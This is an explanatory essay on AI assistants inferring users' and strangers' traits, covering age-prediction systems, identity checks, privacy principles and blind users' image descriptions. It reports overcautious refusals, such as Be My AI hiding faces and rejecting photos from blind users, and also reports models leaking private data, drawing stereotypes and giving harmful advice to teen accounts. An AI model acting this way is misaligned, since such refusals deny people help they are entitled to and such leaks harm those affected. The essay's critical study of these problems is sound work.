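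The warning against overgeneralising in OpenAI's October 2026 guidance would help here. But in the same guidance, OpenAI prefers using a person's history without mentioning it, which makes users less likely to discover a wrong note.

### Tailoring the answer or asking first

Ignoring a user's traits altogether would sometimes be dangerous. Aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children and teenagers, so an assistant should not recommend it to a feverish 14-year-old. Some acne drugs cause severe birth defects, so it matters whether a user could become pregnant. Tailoring can also be useful when less is at stake. Weeber and colleagues cite research in which adapting answers to users' gender or race made the answers more helpful.

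These reasons justify knowing the trait but not guessing it. Kimi was wrong about gender in roughly four out of ten conversations. If an assistant relied on such guesses when giving advice about acne drugs, it would leave out the pregnancy warning for many of the people who need it. It could instead ask, in one line, whether the user could be pregnant.

An assistant can often avoid asking about a trait, as well as inferring it, by stating a rule and letting the user apply it. For example, it can write that nobody under 16 should take aspirin for a fever unless a doctor advises it. This works best when the answer depends on one or two facts. If the advice varies with age, sex, weight and existing illnesses, a list of every alternative becomes unreadable, and it is better to ask a few questions.

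Asking has drawbacks too. A user who wants a film for the evening doesn't want to answer a list of questions, and a question about race or sexual orientation may be more intrusive than an unspoken guess. For films, it is better to ask what the user has enjoyed before. For questions about salary or a tenant's legal rights, the assistant usually doesn't need to ask about the user's race, because it should not change the answer.

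Assistants can also adapt to users in ways that neither the user nor the company intended. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that companies deploying AI should disclose information about their users and about personalisation, and should evaluate their systems for fairness. Evaluation is needed because a page listing everything an assistant had saved or inferred about a user would not show, for example, that the user's questions about job hunting last week had led the assistant to suggest a lower salary today.

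## Why do companies estimate users' ages?

Companies estimate users' ages because they face pressure from lawsuits, regulators and new laws to treat minors differently from adults, and a minor can easily enter a false date of birth. OpenAI predicts which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 and restricts those accounts. Anthropic looks for minors to exclude them, since Claude is for adults only. The estimates can be badly wrong. At one stage, ChatGPT's system reportedly misclassified about one in eight minors as adults.

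### How ChatGPT's system works

A dedicated model, separate from the assistant's own answers, estimates whether an account likely belongs to a minor. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts. Questions about algebra homework every weekday at five o'clock may come from a pupil, a parent or a tutor.

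The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the under-18 version. OpenAI says the system defaults to the under-18 version if its estimate is uncertain or it lacks information.

An account flagged as probably belonging to a minor stays open, but ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also reduces content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming, so a guess about a user's age can affect how ChatGPT discusses weight. OpenAI does not show ads to these accounts, so it loses some revenue whenever it flags a user of an ad-supported plan.

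When an updated prediction moves adults to the teenage version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can verify it through Persona, an identity-checking company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, and stops predicting age for that account.

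An adult may therefore have to contest an age estimate by submitting to a second one based on their face. That should work well for most people over 30, but less well for a 19-year-old without an ID, because even the best models in Ren and colleagues' study of face photos were off by several years on average.

In January, OpenAI wrote that users placed in the wrong age group would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its help page now says verification is not available for every account, although adults reclassified by an updated prediction can use it at any time.

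### Lawsuits, laws and adult content

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. On 16 September, OpenAI announced that it was building an age-prediction system and would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) notes that the company faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025.

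On 18 December, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) described the system as in the early stages of release. The wider rollout to consumer plans began on 20 January 2026, and the European Union was due to follow some weeks later. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a name for the restricted version and more features, including tutoring that guides pupils through homework, reminders to take breaks and extra alerts for parents. Users go into this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

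Regulators and lawmakers have also pressed for changes. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors. Senators from both parties have sponsored the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban minors from AI companion chatbots and require age verification. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. The court had not ruled by early October 2026, according to *Age Verification Florida* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software.

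Some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the information to app makers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the Claude app blocks people whom the store has identified as under 18. A store's record may be more reliable than a guess based on someone's conversations, but Anthropic cannot correct mistakes in it itself.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to separate adults from minors. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, so the company needed a way to keep minors out. Its January post presented age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". Age prediction thus serves to loosen the rules for adults as well as tighten them for teenagers. OpenAI postponed the adult mode indefinitely in March 2026.

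### How often the estimates are wrong

OpenAI's announcements give no error rates for age prediction. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at one point classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats that figure and says around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. If the rate held for all of them, the system would misclassify about 12 million. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

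The 12% figure covers only minors whom the system missed. The system also wrongly flags adults as minors, but the evidence for this is anecdotal and doesn't establish how often it happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version.

Age estimation can miss minors or wrongly flag adults, and both errors matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that the system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10 minors and flag 45 adults, so a third of the 135 flagged accounts would belong to adults.

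- Minors restricted: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- Minors missed: 100 − 90 = 10
- Adults restricted: 0.05 × 900 = 45
- Share of restricted accounts that belong to adults: 45 ÷ (90 + 45) = one third

The system classifies 94.5% of the accounts correctly, but one in three of the people it restricts is an adult. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, it would restrict 18 minors and 49 adults.

Defaulting to the under-18 version in doubtful cases catches more minors but restricts more adults. Suppose a more cautious setting caught 95% of the minors in the original example and wrongly flagged 10% of the adults. It would restrict five more minors and 45 more adults. That could be worthwhile, since an adult loses some content and has to verify their age, while a missed teenager might get dangerous advice about dieting. But OpenAI has not published the numbers outsiders would need to judge it.

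Estimating a user's age again will not necessarily correct a mistake. The blog Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors in age checks from deterministic ones, which tend to recur for the same person. An adult who coaches a school team and chats about it every afternoon may look like a teenager each time the system updates its estimate.

### A test with accounts registered as adults

*ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the Youth AI Safety Institute in October 2026, reports the most detailed outside test. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. The prompts were about puberty, locker combinations, middle-school coursework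 and needing their parents' permission.

ChatGPT never moved any of these accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13. The assistant acknowledged the age in its replies and sometimes stated it correctly, but the part of the product that sets the safeguards did not act on it. The Institute warns that parents who see such a reply may wrongly assume the protections are on.

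Seven days may be too short for a system that looks at usage over time, and adults posing as teenagers on a few accounts in the San Francisco area may not produce the same patterns as real teenagers. The test therefore doesn't give a general error rate. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to default to the under-18 version when it has incomplete information. An account that is a few days old and whose user claims to be both 19 and 13 seems a clear case for that default.

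The Institute recommends treating every user as underage unless OpenAI has verified that they are an adult. This would remove most of the guessing, but every adult who wanted the full version would have to provide a selfie, an ID or some other proof of age.

### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic runs two easily confused kinds of check, one of which looks for minors. Gizmodo reports that in December 2025 the company announced it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. Anthropic said at the time that it already flagged people who stated in a conversation that they were minors, and that it was developing a way to detect subtler signs. According to SQ Magazine, it can now ask users who show such signs to verify their age through Yoti, an age-checking company that can, for example, estimate their age from a selfie.

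The other kind of check verifies identity. A privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026 allows Anthropic to ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for a government ID and a photo or video of their face. Persona turns the face into a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can compare with the ID picture. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the check affects a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company has flagged for possible policy violations. The check gives these users a way to appeal.

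Anthropic may ask people to verify their "age or identity" under the same policy, PPC Land reports. But comparing a face with an ID establishes that the document belongs to the user, while estimating an age from a selfie infers a personal trait.

In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of US account holders from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched. These estimates can draw on years of activity outside Gemini. Google offers versions of Gemini for children and teenagers, but Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both high-risk and described them as adult products with extra safety features.

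Meta predicts ages across its social networks. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend access to its AI characters for teenagers and for people who claimed to be adults but whom it suspected of being teenagers, based on its age predictions. Minimum-age laws can make such systems affect many users. Meta has blocked more than 750,000 accounts of under-16s in Australia, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

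Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further after it too was sued. It ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 and introduced age checks. In one of the lawsuits, according to CBS News, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

| Company | Does it allow minors? | What happens to a suspected minor? | How can an adult contest it? |
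|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, from 13 | Moves to ChatGPT for Teens | Selfie or ID |
| Anthropic | No | Age check or loss of the account | Selfie or ID |
| Google | Yes, including under-13s with a parent's supervision | Teenage protections on the Google account | Selfie or ID |
| Meta | Yes, from 13 | Teenage protections | Video selfie or ID |
| Character.AI | Yes, but without open-ended chats | Loses open-ended chats | Selfie or ID |

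### Guessing a user's age and guessing a stranger's

OpenAI infers its users' ages, but GPT-4o refused to estimate the ages of people in photos. Later models have given such estimates. A company could defend inferring users' ages while refusing to estimate ages from photos, because the two guesses have different uses and consequences.

OpenAI predicts a ChatGPT user's age to decide which safeguards the account gets. The result goes to OpenAI and appears in the user's settings, and the user can usually challenge a mistake. Someone who asks an assistant about a passer-by, however, may want the answer for any reason or none. That guess goes to a stranger, and the passer-by has no chance to challenge it.

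Protecting young users is a weaker justification for estimating ages if the protection fails. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, December 2026) reported a study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that used accounts set up as 13-year-olds. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% when researchers disguised risky prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that the teenage version refused explicit sexual role play. But that version named a crisis hotline in only 23% of the cases where the institute's experts thought the user needed help, down from 33% before the launch.

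Neither inference depends on consent. OpenAI predicts users' ages by default. A user who objects can email the company, or stop the predictions by verifying their age with Persona if that option is available. Opting out may therefore mean submitting a selfie or a passport, which reveals more than the signals OpenAI was using. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one user complained on Reddit. Proton, which sells a rival assistant, argues that ChatGPT for Teens could make it normal for chatbots to require such data.

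The technology lawyer Tanya Chib similarly criticizes Anthropic's policy for describing biometric checks as the user's choice without explaining what happens to users who decline. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and consent is hardly free if refusing means losing an account.

OpenAI says it never sees the ID or selfie. Anthropic says that Persona holds them outside Anthropic's systems and that its contracts limit what its partners may do with them. An earlier version of Anthropic's help page added that the company could still open the records through Persona's platform when it needed to. These arrangements limit what the AI companies hold, but users must still trust Persona. The Next Web reports a security incident that left roughly 2,500 Persona files accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. OpenAI's seven-day limit reduces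 how much a future breach could expose.

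## Which principles justify the line?

No single principle explains which traits an assistant should refuse to infer. A rule against guessing without good evidence justifies refusing to infer someone's sexual orientation from their face, but not refusing to estimate their age. Privacy and the risk of discrimination are reasons for caution even when a guess is accurate, but how much they matter depends on who is asking and why, which an assistant often can't know. Blind people have the best case against broad refusals, because much of what they ask for is what sighted people can already see.

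### Evidence

Under an evidence rule, an assistant answers only as confidently as the evidence supports, and declines if the evidence supports no useful answer. OpenAI's restriction on ungrounded inference is based on this idea. Its examples for GPT-4V were "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?", which an assistant typically cannot answer from a picture of a person.

The rule works well for sexual orientation. Even a classifier that scores highly on pairs of photos is wrong about most of the people it flags in the general population, so an assistant should decline to guess. For age, models' estimates are off by five or six years on average, which is good enough for "about forty", so the rule calls for a hedged answer rather than a refusal. The rule also lets an assistant say that someone looks heavily built, but not give her body mass index, and say how other people would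 probably classify her race or gender, but not how she identifies.

Whether a picture supports an inference about someone's health depends on what is visible. An insulin pump is strong evidence of diabetes, but models also report signs of illness that aren't there. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a model's suggestion that a woman's direct gaze at the camera might compensate for reduced peripheral vision, although nothing in the picture indicated that she had poor sight.

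A high accuracy score may not be enough to satisfy the rule. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises a study that trained a model to predict online workers' scores on a depression questionnaire from the colours in their social media pictures. Doctors also rely on interviews, medical history and examinations to diagnose depression. The paper calls this kind of shortcut conceptual overfitting, because developers force a complicated concept to fit whatever data they can easily get.

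They also point out that somebody has to choose how high a probability must be to count as a yes. If a model gives an 80% probability that a person has a trait, the answer is yes with a threshold of 79% and no with a threshold of 81%.

On this stricter view, an inference needs a reason that connects the evidence to the trait. This allows inferring diabetes from an insulin pump, which people wear to treat it, but not inferring a trait from the colours in someone's holiday pictures. But the rule would also exclude reliable predictions that are unexplained, such as neural networks' predictions of patients' race from X-rays.

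Either version of the evidence rule will permit more answers as models improve and researchers learn why their predictions work. A model that could recognise sexual orientation from a snapshot might satisfy the rule. It would also be a greater threat to people who keep their orientation private, so the privacy case for refusing to answer would be stronger even though the evidence rule no longer required refusal.

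### The setting the information came from

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in 2004. On this theory, information about a person flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her diabetes with a specialist but not with her employer.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) lists the elements that matter in contextual integrity: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and under what conditions it is shared. Contextual integrity does not require secrecy. *Position* (2025) criticises AI researchers for treating it as a way to minimise data or detect legal violations, and argues that statutes differ from privacy norms. A company could therefore follow every legal list of sensitive traits and still violate people's expectations.

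Under contextual integrity, an assistant would answer only if its answer passes on information in a way that the norms of the original setting allow. The woman in the market can expect passers-by to notice her rough age, build, skin tone and apparent gender, and they may notice the pump too. She probably does not expect a stranger to photograph her and obtain a written conclusion about her illness or sexual orientation.

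Contextual integrity can't produce a fixed list of forbidden traits, because a trait can be acceptable to share in one setting and not in another. If a woman states on her dating profile that she is gay, an assistant respects that setting when it reads the profile aloud to a potential partner, but not when it repeats the information to her employer.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum still want the type of information to count as one consideration among several. They reject what they call privacy nihilism, the view that categories such as "health data" are useless because AI can infer everything from everything. They think its proponents accept exaggerated claims about AI without question.

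The theory is hard to turn into instructions for a model. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls it "a distant ideal" and notes that researchers who try usually build in fixed norms from laws, surveys or their own judgment. An assistant that receives a photo seldom has information about who took it, whether the person pictured agreed or where the answer will go. People may also disagree about the norm itself, since they have only recently been able to ask a machine about strangers.

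A model may break a norm even when its internal states encode it. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that models' internal states distinguished acceptable from unacceptable disclosures almost perfectly, yet the models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of test scenarios. That result concerns disclosure, and models might do better or worse when they have to infer a trait first.

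### Discrimination

A discrimination rule would stop an assistant from sorting people by traits that expose them to unfair treatment. Datta and colleagues describe the history behind this concern. In the nineteenth century, the criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that physical features revealed born criminals. Nazi authorities later measured skulls and noses to classify people by race. Today, 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity, and six members of the United Nations can punish it with death.

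This argument applies even when the inference is wrong. Lombroso's theory was false, but people could still suffer because of it. If the police in one of those 66 countries wrongly believe that a man is gay, he is still in danger.

Taken literally, the rule covers all six traits, because employers, landlords and insurers can treat people unfairly over their age, weight or illness as well as their race. A company that wanted to allow some of these inferences would have to rank them by the harm they might cause. It might then treat sexual orientation more strictly than age, although a 58-year-old looking for work might have more reason to worry about age.

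A bigger problem is that discrimination depends on how someone uses the answer. A user who asks how old a man looks may be curious or about to reject his job application, and the question is the same in both cases. An assistant can respond to obvious signs, such as a request to shortlist candidates from 30 portraits, but a recruiter can avoid giving these signs by uploading one portrait at a time. Usage policies and account monitoring therefore suit this principle better than refusing individual questions, because they can cover more than one conversation.

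### Identity labels

Some labels would still be wrong even if the assistant had a better view of the person. Under a self-description rule, an assistant would describe what is visible and use an identity label only if the person has chosen it.

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people for *It's Complicated*. All used screen readers, software that reads aloud what is on a screen, and all were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, or more than one of these. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, usually over their race or gender, and 13 said it had affected them badly. Those 13 included nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants but only four of the 17 people of colour. One Indian participant said other blind people often assumed from her voice that she was white.

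The self-description rule is strictest about gender, race and sexual orientation. It matters less for age, because people don't choose their date of birth, and for body size, which anyone can measure. Health is mixed, because a label such as "disabled" can name an identity as well as a medical condition. One participant was proud to be blind and autistic but would gladly have accepted a cure for several chronic illnesses.

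The rule can apply even when a guess is correct. For example, an assistant might tell a user that a colleague is probably transgender. If she is transgender but has told nobody at work, the correct guess does more harm than a wrong one might have done.

### Consent and purpose

A consent rule would allow an inference only if the person had agreed to it or its purpose was important enough to justify making it without their agreement. Twenty-four of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed thought AI descriptions of appearance could be ethical only if people controlled how the system described them and could opt in or out.

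A rule based on consent would treat all six traits the same. A user could ask about any of them if the woman agreed, and about none of them, not even her age, if she didn't. Consent also doesn't improve the evidence. If she asks whether she looks gay, an assistant has her permission to answer but still has little to base an answer on.

Strangers in photos are rarely available to ask, so in practice much depends on the purpose. A user can lie about the purpose, but the company that builds a product can often establish it. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) reproduces a modified version of the instructions for Be My AI, an app for blind people. The instructions tell the model that it is "assisting a blind person in a chat" and that it may describe adult content. A general assistant has no such assurance about its users, because anyone can claim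 to be blind.

### The rules applied to the six traits

The table applies three of the rules to one question from a stranger about the woman in the market. It leaves out the rules on discrimination and consent because, read literally, they treat all six traits alike.

| Trait | Evidence | Original setting | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Say how others would probably classify her | Describe what passers-by can see | Describe her skin and hair |
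| Gender | Say how others would probably classify her | Describe what passers-by can see | Describe her hair and clothes |
| Age | Give a range | Give a range | Give a range |
| Body size | Describe her build broadly | Describe her build broadly | Describe her build broadly |
| Health | Answer if a visible sign supports it | Decline to diagnose | Answer, unless it labels an identity |
| Sexual orientation | Decline | Decline | Decline |

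All three rules forbid answering the question about sexual orientation but allow a rough estimate of age. A company whose assistant refuses to estimate a stranger's age therefore needs a different reason, such as the lack of consent or the risk that employers will misuse the answer. Those reasons apply just as well to many descriptions that assistants give freely.

### What blind people asked for

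Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers who described things to them over video. In March 2023, it started testing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photos from a user's phone. OpenAI reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people took part until early August. By September, the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

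Testers repeatedly asked for information that sighted people can already see, including descriptions of their own faces. One tester thanked the companies for descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

Equal access supports describing the woman's long dark hair and build to a blind shopper. Everyone else in the market can see these details, so withholding them does very little to protect her and leaves him knowing less than the people around him. Contextual integrity also supports describing her, because he would learn roughly what she already expects strangers to notice.

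The argument covers only what sighted people can see, so it supports describing the rainbow badge but not guessing whether its wearer is gay. A description also differs from a glance because the photo goes to a company. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, a current help page, the app sends photos to OpenAI and keeps the descriptions for 30 days unless the user chooses to save them for longer.

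### When the app hid faces

During the pilot, the app stopped describing faces. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a July 2023 *New York Times* report, describes how this affected Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand. He had used the app to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, but then it began telling him it had obscured people's faces for privacy reasons. He felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

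Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could recognise some public figures. OpenAI also feared that the model would comment on people's gender or emotional state. Laws in Illinois and Europe required consent to use biometric data. Other companies were at least as cautious. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, deleted uploaded pictures of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, and Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred them.

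The restrictions on Be My AI changed several times in September. On the 8th, a user of AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind people who use Apple products, wrote that the app could describe faces again. Another was grateful but complained that it still arbitrarily rejected some photos and questions as inappropriate. Soon afterwards, the app began to reject every picture that contained a face, according to David Redmond, writing for Vision Ireland, an organisation for blind people. He describes furious arguments in Facebook groups.

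Be My Eyes took its users' side in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), a statement published on 18 September. It distinguished identifying people, which it acknowledged was legally complicated, from "basic facial and human descriptions". Without descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The next morning, Redmond reports, Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and the app was soon describing faces again. The company's chief executive confirmed that the feature was working but did not explain why.

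OpenAI gave its own reply on 25 September in the GPT-4V system card, defending its plan to describe faces without naming anyone, which it said would give blind people "a more equitable experience". Be My Eyes announced the wider release the same day in *Announcing ‘Be My AI,’ Soon Available for Hundreds of Thousands* (2023). OpenAI still trained GPT-4V to refuse questions about age and race, so its concession was for one product with a known purpose.

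OpenAI had some reason for caution, since Redmond writes that the app once gave him a person's name without his asking. He compares the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs even if they object to animals in their cars, and asks whether a blind person's right to a description should similarly outweigh a stranger's wish not to have AI analyse their face. The comparison is imperfect because the stranger, unlike the driver, may not know about the analysis.

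### How the tools describe people now

Be My Eyes says on its help page that Be My AI can describe pictures containing faces but cannot identify people or give "detailed information" about them. In Illinois, Be My AI does not describe faces at all. The company believes its descriptions are legal there but fears a lawsuit that could endanger the service for everyone else. That risk may have shrunk. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, notes that between 2023 and 2024 the state's legislature and supreme court and a federal appeals court all sided with defendants, largely for the first time.

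In practice, Be My AI has named several personal traits. For *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 visually impaired users and collected 50 of the app's descriptions from them and from public posts. The descriptions called people "woman" or "man", gave one person's age as "late twenties or early thirties" and identified another as East Asian. One participant was pleased to learn from a picture that her friend was East Asian, because a blind person does not always know such things.

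Eight of Xie and colleagues' participants found the descriptions of people inaccurate or insensitive. The app mistook a hidden ponytail for short hair and got the person's gender wrong. It described another woman with short hair only as "a person". It called someone "an old woman" because her hair was grey, and the participant who reported this would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". The public posts date from the app's first six months, so they may not reflect how the app describes people today.

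At the time of Bennett and colleagues' interviews, Microsoft's Seeing AI, a similar app, sometimes estimated people's age and gender. Some participants used it as a party game. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, said the app had sometimes labeled them a 35-year-old woman and other times a 50-year-old man.

People also use these tools on themselves, which removes the problem of consent but creates others. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* (2026) describes how the blind journalist Milagros Costabel uses Be My Eyes when she applies skin-care products. She values the independence, but blind people have little choice but to trust the model's assessment of how they look.

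### Describing appearance without naming an identity

Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study had reasons to want both more description and less. They wanted to know what others looked like, particularly when people were discussing race, gender or disability. One participant learned only after some time that a colleague who had complained about unequal pay was Black. As a woman of colour herself, the participant wished she had had that conversation with her colleague earlier.

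Twenty-four of the 25 participants recommended concrete visual details when a description's writer could not confirm someone's identity. The description would mention skin tone instead of race, hair and clothes instead of gender, and a white cane instead of a disability. If the writer could ask the person or check their profile, participants wanted the description to use the person's own words.

For the market photo, this might produce "a person with light brown skin and long dark hair, wearing a rainbow badge and a small medical device on one arm". The description does not mention race, gender, illness or sexual orientation. A blind user learns most of what a sighted user would see and can decide whether to draw any conclusions.

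Some of the people the proposal is meant to help have criticised it. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to somebody who has never seen colour. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, because this affirmed it. Two participants thought that leaving out a sighted writer's assumption about someone's identity withholds information from blind readers. Others worried that mentioning appearance in every description would give it too much emphasis.

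The blind participants disagreed even more about whether AI should write the descriptions. Six favoured releasing AI descriptions despite the risk of bias, nine wanted to wait for better safeguards, and ten doubted that AI was suitable at all. Bennett and colleagues recruited them through activist groups, so other blind people may feel differently.

Preferences also depend on where a picture appears. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that they wanted different details about pictures on news sites, shops, social networks and dating sites. This makes any single default hard to defend. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) contrasts Facebook's automatic descriptions with those that museums write by hand. Museum staff can consider each portrait individually, but an app that produces 25,000 descriptions a day needs a general rule.

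Describing a person's appearance mostly avoids misrepresenting them, but it does much less to prevent discrimination, because a recruiter can sort applicants by skin tone almost as easily as by race. It also works less well for some traits, such as age. A blind user learns less from "grey hair" than from "about seventy", and some people go grey at thirty, so a hedged age range may be both more useful and less misleading.

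### Refusals that hide an inference

Another objection to refusals is that they stop a model from stating a guess but not from making or using one. The image models that Datta and colleagues tested, for example, refused to say whether people were gay but still drew stereotyped "gay" faces. Assistants can also tailor advice to a trait they never mention. If a model is going to rely on a guess, it may seem better for people to see it so they can challenge it.

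That reasoning is sound when the guess is about the user, who can correct it, but much weaker when it is about a stranger in a photo. If an assistant tells a user that a colleague looks gay, the colleague has no chance to object, and the user has learned something false or private. A refusal prevents this harm even if an association remains in the model. Companies still need to test whether that association affects other answers, such as stories or job recommendations, because the rate of direct answers doesn't measure those effects.

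### Audits that need labels

To test whether a system treats groups differently, researchers first need to know who belongs to each group. Datta and colleagues needed roughly equal numbers of male-looking and female-looking faces, so they used a classifier to estimate apparent gender, but they warned that such estimates are unreliable. OpenAI also needed labelled faces to check whether GPT-4V performed equally well across groups.

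Removing labels for personal traits does not remove bias. Bennett and colleagues cite a CV-screening tool that Amazon abandoned because it picked up on gendered language in applications and favoured men. An employer that didn't know its applicants' gender would have had trouble noticing this bias.

Asking people to describe themselves respects how they identify, and the usual reply is that auditors should do this. But they can't ask the people in old archives or advertisements, and some applicants will decline to answer.

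Guessed labels also distort the results. Suppose a company rejects 40% of 500 applicants from one group and 20% of 500 from another, and a model assigns a random 10% of each group to the other. The measured rejection rates would be about 38% and 22%, which shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 16.

- Labelled as the first group: 450 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.20 = 190 rejected out of 500, or 38%
- Labelled as the second group: 450 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.40 = 110 rejected out of 500, or 22%

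The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the audit shows 16. An auditor who knew the error rate could correct for it. If the errors were not random, for example because the model mislabelled successful applicants more often, the audit could overstate or understate the gap.

For some audits, a guess about what race others see in someone may still be a better label than the race that person reports. A recruiter who discriminates based on a photo reacts to the race he thinks he sees, whatever the applicant would have written on a form.

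Audits therefore justify some labelling, but not an assistant that labels anyone for any user. An auditor needs totals for each group and does not need to show individual labels to the people who do the hiring. A company could offer labelling for audits as a separate service, with a contract and restricted access. In an ordinary conversation, an auditor and a recruiter who intends to discriminate might upload the same 400 photos and ask for the same labels.
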